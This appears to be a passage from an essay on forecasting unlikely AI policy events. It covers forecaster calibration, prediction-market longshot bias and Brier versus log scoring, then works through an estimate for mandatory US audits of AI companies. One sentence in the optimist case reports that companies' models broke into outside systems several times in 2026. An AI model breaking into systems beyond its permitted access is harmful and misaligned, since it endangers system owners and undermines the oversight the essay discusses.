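Experts' style of thinking affected the accuracy of their forecasts, but their credentials made little difference. Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011) describes "hedgehogs", experts who applied one favourite idea to everything. They were far more likely to say "certain" or "impossible", and they forecast worse than "foxes", who drew on many sources and often said "maybe". A critic who calls a treaty impossible because countries always race for an advantage sounds like a hedgehog.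 That is a reason to ask for more evidence, though hedgehogs are sometimes right. The economist John Cochrane, replying to Gardner and Tetlock, defended reasoning from a few basic principles as the only hope in policy debates.

### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams in the forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers made more than a million forecasts about over 500 events, such as the 2012 Russian presidential election. Each year the project named roughly the most accurate 2 per cent of its forecasters "superforecasters".

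The rounding study by Friedman and colleagues, which used forecasts from these tournaments, is good evidence that careful forecasters can usefully distinguish between low probabilities. It is much harder to say whether the superforecasters' 1 per cent events happened 1 per cent of the time, because a million forecasts of 500 events still give only 500 outcomes. If the superforecasters had put 100 of those events at 1 per cent, they would have expected one to happen, and zero or two would hardly have counted against them. The tournaments also weren't designed to test forecasts of extremely rare events. Their sponsors wanted to improve analysts' everyday judgements, so the questions had to resolve quickly.

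Superforecasters have done badly on at least one set of AI developments they thought unlikely. In the 2022 tournament that produced the estimates of extinction risk quoted earlier, participants also predicted how well AI systems would score on four benchmarks. According to You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the levels that AI reached by 2025, and experts in the field gave 24.6 per cent.

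If the four results were independent and each had a 9.7 per cent chance, all four would happen about once in 11,000 tries. But they weren't independent, because faster progress in AI raises every score, and the four surprises may amount to little more than one. The mistake still matters for policy forecasts, because someone who expects AI to improve slowly will also expect fewer alarming incidents and so set the odds of a pause or a ban too low.

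### Cheap contracts on Kalshi

Traders in prediction markets lose money when they are wrong, so they have reason to be careful. A Kalshi contract pays $1 if an event happens, and the exchange's website shows a price of 3 cents as a 3 per cent chance.

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) compares prices with outcomes for 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025. It leaves out thinly traded contracts and uses prices from the last ten days before each market closed. Higher-priced contracts won more often. But people who bought contracts for under 10 cents lost more than 60 per cent of their money on average, while those who paid over 50 cents made a small profit. Economists call this pattern favourite–longshot bias, after racegoers who bet too much on horses with little chance.

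The study's regression for "Yes" contracts gives a rough way to convert a price into a probability:

probability = 1.034 × price − 1.7,

with the price in cents and the probability in per cent.

| Price | Implied probability |
|---|---|
| 3 cents | 1.4 per cent |
| 5 cents | 3.4 per cent |
| 10 cents | 8.6 per cent |
| 20 cents | 19 per cent |
| 50 cents | 50 per cent |

The formula fails at the lowest prices, where it gives a 1-cent contract a negative chance, so the first row is only approximate. With the corresponding figures for political contracts, a price of 3 cents implies a chance of about 1.2 per cent. Bürgi and colleagues see some sign that the bias is weakening, because the link between price and profit was looser in 2025. But their 2025 figures also imply a chance of about 1.2 per cent at 3 cents, so the cheapest contracts seem to have been as overpriced as before.

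A 3-cent price can overstate an event's probability, partly because betting against the event earns so little. A trader has to put up 97 cents to gain 3, a return of about 3 per cent. If the deadline is a year away and a savings account pays 4 per cent, even a trader who is certain of winning would do better to leave the money in the bank, unless the exchange pays interest on it. The price can therefore stay at 3 cents even when hardly anyone believes the chance is as high as 3 per cent.

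That can't explain losses in the last ten days of a market. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce the pattern with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. Fees also contribute. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* shows that they produce a form of the bias even when prices would otherwise be accurate. Some buyers also just like to bet that something will happen. Bartlett's *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (2026), which uses 41.6 million trades, found that Kalshi's traders bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle No.

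Kalshi's lowest price is 1 cent, so a trader who thinks an event has a 0.1 per cent chance cannot trade at a price that low. Other markets may differ, and earlier research on the Iowa Electronic Markets, which charged no fees, did not find that low prices overstated the odds. But if a Kalshi contract on an AI treaty trades at 3 cents with a year left before its deadline, 1 to 2 per cent is a better estimate of the probability than 3 per cent. When an expert calls an event impossible, the implied probability usually needs to be adjusted upwards.

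### How little a single "no" can show

Suppose one forecaster gives a bill a 2 per cent chance of passing, another gives it 20 per cent, and the bill fails. They had put the chance of failure at 98 and 80 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2, so someone who had trusted both equally should now favour the first by only 55 to 45.

If the bill had passed, the ratio would have been 0.20/0.02, or ten to one in favour of the second forecaster. That would have been fairly strong evidence that the first forecaster was wrong, but not proof. *Forecasting the Trumpocalypse* uses the term "wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy" for treating such evidence as proof.

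Evidence from failures builds up slowly. It takes 15 independent failures to favour a success probability of 2 per cent over one of 20 per cent by 20 to 1, and about 330 to favour 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by the same margin.

If none of n independent events happens, the highest plausible rate is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that none of the events happens if each has probability p, equal to 5 per cent and solving for p. This is why it takes 300 failures to rule out a rate of 1 per cent, as mentioned earlier.

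| Independent questions, all "no" | Highest rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 per cent |
| 30 | 10 per cent |
| 100 | 3 per cent |
| 300 | 1 per cent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 per cent |

(The rule is slightly too high for short records. For ten questions it gives 30 per cent instead of 26.)

Political questions are seldom independent. Three hundred bills before the same Congress face the same party leaders and the same president, so they tend to fail together. Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If n questions come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of r, they are worth about

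n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent questions. With 300 questions in six groups of 50 and a correlation of only 0.1, that is 300/5.9, or about 51. The highest plausible rate is then about 6 per cent instead of 1.

More questions from the same quiet years won't fix this. They also wouldn't test the chance of a law passing after a crisis, which made up most of the estimate for the superintelligence ban.

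### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a penalty, which can be averaged over many questions. One of the most common is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Tetlock's tournaments added up the squares for every possible outcome, which doubles the penalty on a yes-or-no question. The log score is another penalty, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened.

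| Forecast | Brier, event fails to happen | Brier, event happens | Log, event fails to happen | Log, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |

Under either rule, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating what they believe, but the rules differ in how much a given mistake adds to the penalty. Suppose an event has a 1 per cent chance and a forecaster says 0.1 per cent. The expected Brier penalty rises by the square of the error, (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, slightly less than if the forecaster had said 51 per cent when the chance was 50. The Brier score therefore reflects accuracy in the middle of the scale but barely changes when a forecaster confuses one in a hundred with one in a thousand.

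With the log score, the same mistake adds about 0.014 to the expected penalty, about 70 times as much as saying 51% instead of 50%. The log score therefore rewards people who keep very low probabilities for events that hardly ever happen. Anyone who gives a probability of zero to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

Metaculus compares two forecasters by taking 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*. If one forecaster gives an event a 0.1 per cent chance and the other gives it 1 per cent, the first gains 0.9 points if the event doesn't happen and loses 230 if it does. It takes about 250 such gains to make up for one such loss.

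A drawback of the log score is that one surprise can outweigh hundreds of good forecasts. A single event, or a single doubtful ruling on whether it happened, may then decide who scores best.

### Scoring forecasts of AI policy

In spring 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause, brought together about 20 experts and professional forecasters for a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the median forecast for each question, usually from five or six people. The participants saw little chance of meaningful American AI policy before 2027, with "meaningful" defined as noticeably reducing existential risk.

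Ten of the forecasts about policy and politics have reached their deadlines, not counting one that applied only if a disaster happened first. Seven of the ten are about whether a particular leader would publicly oppose racing to build AI. The leaders are the two presidents, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, Google's Jeff Dean and Yann LeCun, then at Meta.

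| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president opposes AI racing by 2025 | 8.5 per cent | No | 0.007 | 0.09 |
| Chinese president does so | 5 | No | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| Altman, Hassabis do so (two forecasts) | About 25 each | No | 0.063 each | 0.29 each |
| Schmidt, Dean, LeCun do so (three forecasts) | About 10 each | No | 0.010 each | 0.11 each |
| Both candidates discuss AI meaningfully in a 2024 presidential debate | 40 | No | 0.160 | 0.51 |
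| US restricts computing power for training by 2025, if there is no moderate AI catastrophe first | 10 | No | 0.010 | 0.11 |
| US requires developers to report large training runs by 2026 | 15 | Yes | 0.723 | 1.90 |
| Average of all ten | | | 0.106 | 0.35 |

Aldred's summary doesn't include the questions' full resolution criteria, so these outcomes are judgements. If "by 2025" meant the end of that year, the Schmidt question might count as a Yes, because in March 2025 he co-wrote a paper warning against an all-out American race for superintelligence. The reporting question is the most important to get right. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The outcome is Yes if the government only had to impose such a rule before 2026, and No if the rule had to last until then.

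The forecasts add up to about 1.6 expected events, and one happened, so they look reasonably well calibrated. They look less impressive next to those of an imaginary critic who gave every event a 1 per cent chance. The critic's average Brier score is slightly better than the workshop's (0.098 against 0.106), but the critic's average log score is clearly worse (0.47 against 0.35). The two rules give different rankings only because of the executive order. If the reporting question resolved No, the critic would score much better under both.

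Public forecasting sites provide a little more evidence. Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training* asked whether that would happen before 1 January 2025, and it resolved No. An executive order would have been enough if it restricted large training runs, for example by requiring permits. Biden's order required only reports, so it did not count here, although it resolved the workshop's question Yes.

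One commenter put the Manifold question at 15 to 20 per cent, for a Brier penalty of 0.02 to 0.04. In October 2024, the Metaculus community put the question about a company pause at 5 per cent, for a penalty of 0.0025. These two bring the total to twelve forecasts, with one Yes outcome.

The twelve forecasts are not a random sample. The workshop picked questions that its organizers thought important for reducing risk, and the other two are included because they cover the same kinds of measure. Seven of the twelve forecasts were at 10 per cent or below, and none of those seven events happened. If the events were independent, events like them could still happen as often as about a third of the time. The record slightly favours giving all seven events 1 per cent over the actual forecasts, by a ratio of 1.7 to one. It does not test probabilities below 1 per cent, because none of the twelve forecasts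 was below 5 per cent.

More of the workshop's forecasts have a deadline of 1 January 2027, including 15 per cent for American restrictions on computing power, 7 per cent for limits on how AI models can call one another through software, and 50 per cent for three of the largest AI companies jointly committing to constrain the development or deployment of AI. The joint commitment may already have happened, because at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set.

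The fair way to score the Seoul promise is to wait for its deadline and score it together with every other question that has the same deadline. A question can resolve Yes early, but it can't resolve No until the deadline. Anyone who scores questions as they settle will therefore see too many Yeses at first and think that forecasters were too dismissive.

### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. The leading comparison is ForecastBench, in which the Forecasting Research Institute scores AI systems and superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms and on questions it generates from economic and other data. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points in late 2025 and projected that AI would catch up around November 2026. Its *AI models have likely reached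 parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and others from xAI and Google DeepMind were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which are often about one-off events.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, objects that AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from 2024 rather than current ones. The institute accepts that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. But Metaculus found a similar result with people who were forecasting in 2026. Its team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 points a question on 99 questions, a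 difference that could be due to chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

Neither result shows that the small probabilities are right. ForecastBench uses Brier scores, and forecasting 0.1 per cent when the true chance is 1 per cent worsens the expected score by only about 0.00008, roughly a two-hundredth of the gap that once separated superforecasters from AI. A system could make that mistake on every unlikely event and barely move in the rankings. The Metaculus comparison uses logarithmic scores, which penalise such mistakes more heavily, but only 63 of its 99 questions had yes-or-no answers. Even if two-thirds of those resolved No and the bots had given all 42 tiny odds, that record would only rule out such events happening more than about 7 per cent of the time.

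*The Copier Line* reports that of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human and AI, 442 did worse than the market price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it. A system that stays close to the market price will score well, but it will also give long shots too high a probability wherever the market overprices them.

A bot's instructions can also lower its forecasts. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world changes slowly most of the time. That advice is sensible for most questions, but for a proposal like a pause it may lead a bot to restate the usual dismissal as a probability. There seems to be no published test of AI forecasts below 1 per cent on political questions, so someone who gets "0.3 per cent" from a chatbot should ask which past cases support it.

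### A record one person can keep

Weather forecasters are among the best-calibrated professionals. Gardner and Tetlock attribute this to forecasters making explicit predictions and revising them after quick, clear feedback. Someone who often calls AI policies unrealistic can get similar feedback by predicting events that will be settled sooner than a treaty would be.

They should practise on questions close to the ones they care about. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock says that calibration training carries over only modestly from one subject to another, so skill at poker odds may not help much with legislation. US state AI bills are better practice, because legislatures introduce hundreds every year and most pass or fail within months.

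To avoid choosing convenient cases, a forecaster can select them by a fixed rule, such as taking the first 60 AI bills introduced after 1 January. They then write down the probability that the governor will sign each bill by the end of the year. Metaculus's bots have to note four things before they answer: how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one way the answer could be No, and one way it could be Yes. A person can do the same in a minute or two, though people who dismiss a proposal tend to skip the last item.

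At the end of the year, the forecaster adds up the 60 probabilities. If they average 7 per cent, the expected number of new laws is 4.2. Three or six new laws would be no clear sign of error. If ten bills pass, the forecasts were probably too low, because independent events with those odds would produce ten or more only about 1 per cent of the time. Checking the forecasts below 5 per cent separately from those between 5 and 20 per cent may show which forecasts were too low, though each group will contain only a few laws.

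A forecaster can also check their estimates without waiting for outcomes, by estimating the probability of the same event for two deadlines. They make the two estimates several weeks apart so that they don't remember the first answer. Many people give nearly the same figure for one year and for ten because, as Tetlock and colleagues note, they underestimate how fast risk adds up. Somebody who gives a binding limit on AI training a 3 per cent chance by 2028 and also 3 per cent by 2040 has probably judged how far-fetched the idea feels and ignored the dates.

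Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of “Superforecasting”* quotes the book's finding that a tutorial of about an hour improved forecasting accuracy by roughly 10 per cent over a whole tournament year.

One person's record will never be long enough to check probabilities below 1 per cent. A forecaster who covers 60 bills a year needs five years to reach 300 bills, and bills in the same year tend to pass or fail together. For probabilities this low, the forecaster has to rely on counts of past cases that other people have compiled. For probabilities between about 3 and 20 per cent, two or three years of records can reveal a large error, and the forecaster can correct it without better political judgement. A critic whose 3 per cent events keep happening 10 per cent of the time can judge proposals as before and say "10 per cent" instead.

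## A full estimate: mandatory outside audits of AI companies in the United States

"Making outside safety audits of leading AI companies mandatory under federal law is unrealistic." As of December 2026, there is more evidence about this claim than about similar claims about a pause or a ban, because the companies have already promised to hire auditors, one state requires audits, and members of both parties have proposed a federal requirement.

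### Where things stood in December 2026

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". They were Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the AI division of SpaceX. As Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the accord sets out four layers of checks on the companies, with roles for outside evaluators and independent board members.

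The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, those standards are for the companies' internal controls, so they don't define what an audit must cover. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

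California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Illinois acted last, on 6 July 2026, with a law that requires large AI companies to have yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* treats the audits as the main difference between the Illinois law and the other two.

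That summer the heads of three AI companies published proposals for regulation. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* found that all three want outsiders to test frontier models before public release, but they disagree about who should have the final say. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block releases. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews by an industry-funded body, which might become mandatory later. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposes an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify companies and countries. Only Amodei's plan is clearly a federal mandate from the start, so the three proposals are weaker evidence for a mandate than you would think from the headline.

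OpenAI went further in September, when it endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside assessments. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July.

Members of Congress have made other proposals. In November, two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which the Republican, Celeste Maloy, said "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026), *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A milder Senate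 measure would only make companies disclose more, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce it (Gold (2026), *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

### The forecasting question

The claim needs a defined event, a deadline and a judge. One version is:

*Before 1 January 2029, will the United States enact a federal law, or issue a final regulation, that requires the developers of the most capable AI models to have an outside organization audit their safety practices at least once a year?*

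The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give companies a year after enactment to arrange their first audits. If President Trump signed it in mid-2028, no company would have to be audited before the question's deadline, so the question should be whether the law has been signed, not whether an audit has taken place.

The bill would also require two kinds of check. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own published safety rules. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a federally licensed organization to assess, at least every six months, whether the rules are good enough. A company with weak rules could pass the first check and fail the second. Either check counts for this estimate,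 and the probability would be lower if the question required the second.

The requirement must cover at least four of the six companies that signed the Accord, and the auditor may not have a financial stake in the company it audits. State laws don't count. Orders about a single model don't count either, which matters because, as Axios notes, the federal government intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to particular models. A standing federal measure that is stricter than an audit, such as approval before release, does count. The published text of the law or regulation settles any dispute.

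### A ladder of strictness

Audits are one of several measures that people call unrealistic, and a forecaster can check the estimate for one measure against the estimates for the others. To do this, the forecaster ranks the measures from mildest to strictest and defines each level as "at least this strict". A ban then counts towards every level below it, so a stricter level can't be more probable than a milder one.

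| Rung, by the end of 2028 | Nearest example | One critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leading companies are committed to disclosing safety information, by promise or law | California's law | Already reached |
| They are committed to outside audits, by promise or law | The White House Accord | Already reached |
| Federal law requires outside audits | FRONTIER Act | 3 per cent |
| Federal law requires approval before release | Amodei's proposed agency | 6 per cent |
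| Federal law imposes a pause | None in force | 2 per cent |
| Federal law bans superintelligence | Sanders–Casar bill | 0.5 per cent |

The critic in this invented example has contradicted themselves. If there is a 6 per cent chance of approval before release or something stricter, the chance of mandatory audits or something stricter can't be 3 per cent. People make this mistake when they judge each proposal separately. A critic might think of the slow progress of the FRONTIER Act when judging audits, and of the more dramatic Senate draft when judging approval.

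Perhaps the critic meant the chance that Congress stops at exactly that rung. In that case the figures are consistent, but they have to be added to get the chance of at least a mandatory audit, which is 3 + 6 + 2 + 0.5, or 11.5 per cent. That is almost four times the critic's figure for audits.

The ladder simplifies strictness, which depends on both what companies must do and whether they can refuse. The Senate disclosure bill would impose a fairly easy requirement, while the Accord is more demanding but voluntary. The two lowest rungs therefore include both promises and laws. The federal government's review of frontier models under a June 2026 executive order would also rank low because it is voluntary. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objects that the review is also confidential.

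### A first estimate from voluntary schemes

The Accord is a voluntary scheme, and Congress has sometimes turned such schemes into law. The closest parallel is financial auditing. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* also compares AI audits to financial ones. Most companies on the New York Stock Exchange paid outside auditors before Congress required audited accounts in the 1930s. Voluntary financial auditing has no clear starting date, but ten other schemes do.

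| Scheme | Voluntary from | Federal requirement | Years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front seat belts in new cars | 1964 | 1967 | 3 |
| Security rules for chemical plants | 2002 | 2006 | 4 |
| Nutrition labels on food | 1973 | 1990 | 17 |
| Outside reviews of audit firms | 1977 | 2002 | 25 |
| Reliability standards for the electricity grid | 1968 | 2005 | 37 |
| AI companies' safety promises to President Biden | 2023 | None | 3 |
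| Cybersecurity framework for private companies | 2014 | None | 12 |
| Video game ratings | 1994 | None | 32 |
| Recombinant DNA rules in private laboratories | 1976 | None | 50 |
| Film ratings | 1968 | None | 58 |

Five of the ten schemes became mandatory, but most of those took decades, so 50 per cent is far too high an estimate for the next two years. Together the ten schemes spent 241 years without a federal requirement. The rate is therefore 5/241, or about 2.1 per cent a year, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.979², or about 4 per cent, over two years.

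The next step is to adjust the odds for evidence about this particular case. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 4 per cent is 4 to 96. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor. The factor is how many times as often such evidence appears when a federal requirement is less than two years away as when it isn't. These factors and all the probabilities that follow are illustrative judgements, and another forecaster could defend different ones.

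A detailed bill with sponsors from both parties multiplies the odds by perhaps 3. The factor isn't larger because such bills can wait a long time. Proposals to make the grid standards mandatory were before Congress for several years, and passed only after the blackout of 2003 had cut power to about 50 million people. The support of a leading company and the example of Illinois together double the odds. Seat belts are an encouraging precedent, since several states required them before the federal government did. But the president's preference for what he calls "self-policing" halves the odds.

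Together the factors multiply the odds by 3 × 2 × ½ = 3, from 4:96 to 12:96, or a probability of about 11 per cent.

### A second estimate from four steps

The other approach is to follow a bill through Congress step by step. Each figure below is the probability that a step succeeds if the earlier ones have, averaged over futures with and without another serious AI incident. The first column of figures is for someone who knows only that several such bills are pending, and the second accounts for the details.

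| Step, before 2029 | First guess | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| A committee approves a bill that requires audits | 50 per cent | 70 per cent |
| That chamber passes it with the requirement intact | 60 | 70 |
| Both chambers agree on one text | 50 | 50 |
| The president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto | 60 | 75 |
| All four | 9 | 18 |

The record on the first step is mixed. Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee session on the FRONTIER Act in September, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. But LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. Like the Sanders–Casar bill, it will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Still, the next Congress has two years, several proposals, and a lead sponsor from each party on the main House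 committee.

Having three sponsors from each party helps with the second step, but Democratic support is not assured. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that when Obernolte and Trahan released an earlier draft in June, the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.

The third step is the hardest, because the proposals conflict over state laws. The June draft would have frozen state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to BillTrack50's summary, the July bill would still override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers over risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but the SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger rules.

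Each side has a reason to hold out. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, quotes Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the act, as wanting uniform national standards. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), a campaign group, and more than a dozen others demanded mandatory independent audits but opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The two sides could still make a deal that gives companies one national rule and safety groups their audits, so the estimate for this step stays at 50 per cent.

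The evidence about the president is also mixed. The Accord mentions future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering giving it legal force. But the task force that oversees it is meant to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). A bill that reached the president would probably have substantial Republican support, so a signature is more likely at that point than it looks today.

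There are other routes to the same event. Congress could attach an audit requirement to the annual defence act without a separate vote on it, or a federal agency could turn part of the Accord into a regulation. If these give a 10 per cent chance when the ordinary route fails, the total is

0.18 + 0.82 × 0.10 ≈ 0.26.

Without rounding along the way, the figure is closer to 27 per cent.

### Combining 11 and 27 per cent

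The two estimates answer the same question, so a forecaster can average them. The ordinary average is 19 per cent. Many forecasters prefer to average the log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p/(1 − p))

| Estimate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 11 per cent | 0.11/0.89 = 0.124 | −2.09 |
| 27 per cent | 0.27/0.73 = 0.370 | −0.99 |
| Average | | −1.54 |

To turn the average back into a probability, the forecaster raises e to the power −1.54, which gives odds of 0.214, and then divides those odds by one plus the odds. The result is 0.214/1.214, or about 18 per cent.

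The choice of average hardly matters here because the two estimates are fairly close, but it matters a great deal for small probabilities. Suppose one method gives 10 per cent and another gives 0.1 per cent. The ordinary average is about 5 per cent, and it would still be about 5 per cent if the second method had given 0.001 per cent. Averaging the log-odds gives about 1 per cent in the first case and about 0.1 per cent in the second.

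Because of that sensitivity, one careless answer of "one in a million" can greatly lower the result, and an answer of zero makes it zero whatever the other answers are. Log-odds are also unsuitable for combining two figures that assume different futures, such as the chances of a superintelligence ban with and without an AI crisis. A forecaster should weight those by the chance of each future, as before.

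The 18 per cent estimate is consistent with the ladder, because the estimate for a law at least as strict as the Sanders–Casar ban was much lower, at about 0.7 per cent by almost the same deadline. A forecaster who accepted both estimates would have to put the probabilities of approval before release and of a pause between them.

### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time shows where more research would help.

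| Change | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 18 per cent |
| Evidence leaves the base-rate odds unchanged, instead of tripling them | 11 |
| Evidence multiplies those odds by 9 | 27 |
| The list omits 20 schemes that each went 20 years without becoming law | 12 |
| Film and game ratings don't belong on the list | 22 |
| The chance that both chambers agree is 25 per cent | 14 |
| The chance that both chambers agree is 75 per cent | 20 |

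The estimate depends most on the judgement of how unusual the present situation is. A historian could improve that judgement by checking how often voluntary schemes had a bipartisan bill and industry support in years when nothing passed.

The list of schemes, like the list of past halts to a technology, probably leaves out forgotten failures, which makes the base rate too high. On the other hand, the film and game ratings may be poor comparisons, because the Constitution's protection of free speech makes it hard for Congress to impose them. Nothing similar rules out safety audits in general, although companies might challenge particular disclosure rules in court.

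### The case for 3 per cent

Someone who thinks 18 per cent is far too high could argue that the Accord has made a law less likely. Companies tend to offer self-regulation when they fear stricter rules from government, and the film industry's ratings have kept Congress from legislating for 58 years. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, has said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, so the White House can treat the problem as solved. The White House has also persuaded the G20 countries to endorse principles that favour light regulation and discourage new regulatory agencies.

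Companies risk little by supporting audits while no vote is near. OpenAI endorsed parts of a bill that had not left committee, and it could still oppose the final text. Illinois governor JB Pritzker complained in July that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass a similar law because many of them are "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Even the main sponsors of the three state laws expect AI to advance faster than governments can act. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) asks the companies to agree on a pacing scheme among themselves in the meantime.

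History also supports the low estimate. Five of the ten schemes in the table became federal requirements, three of them after a major shock: the attacks of September 2001, the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the 2003 blackout. The AI incidents of 2026 were alarming but did far less damage. A sceptic would say that without such a shock, Congress will hold hearings but pass no requirement before 2029.

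### The case for 50 per cent

An optimist would argue that mandatory audits offer AI companies more than most safety measures do. The companies have already agreed to pay for audits, so a legal requirement would add little to their costs, and it would bind competitors that never signed the Accord. In return for accepting the requirement, the companies could get relief from a growing set of state laws.

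The requirement is also popular with legislators who have considered it. The Illinois bill passed with broad support, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026), and the requirement has sponsors from both parties in Congress. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", and the Senate draft would go further than audits. If Congress is seriously discussing the power to block models, a yearly audit is an obvious compromise.

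Finally, an optimist expects more incidents, because the companies' models broke into outside systems several times in 2026 and are becoming more capable. If voluntary auditors find serious problems in 2027, or miss one that later becomes public, Congress will be under pressure to make the audits mandatory. One audit requirement of some kind within two years is enough for a Yes, and that could happen in many ways.

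To reach 3 per cent by the four steps alone, the sceptic has to give each step an average chance of about 42 per cent, while the optimist needs an average of about 84 per cent to reach 50. The adjusted figures above average about 65 per cent, so someone at either extreme should be able to say which step they judge differently. Most would probably name the agreement over state laws, which has the least evidence because neither chamber has yet voted on a bill that combines an audit requirement with an override.

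### Events in 2027 that should change the estimate

A forecaster can decide in advance how news would change the 18 per cent estimate, to guard against treating every development as support for what they already believed.

| Event | Chance of it | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least five of the six companies have named an outside auditor by 31 January | 80 per cent | 17.5 per cent | 20 per cent |
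| The White House task force recommends a binding audit requirement in its report, due around early February | 25 | 33 | 13 |
| Sponsors from both parties introduce a bill with an audit requirement in the new Congress by 31 March | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| A House or Senate committee approves such a bill by 31 December | 45 | 32 | 6.5 |

Each row adjusts the original 18 per cent separately. After one event is settled, the forecaster should recalculate the other rows from the new figure.

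In each row, the possible new estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current estimate. For the task force's report, 0.25 × 33 + 0.75 × 13 = 18. If the average were 25 per cent, the forecaster would expect to be at 25 after the report and should say 25 now. People often break this rule by planning to raise their estimate a lot on good news but leave it unchanged on bad news.

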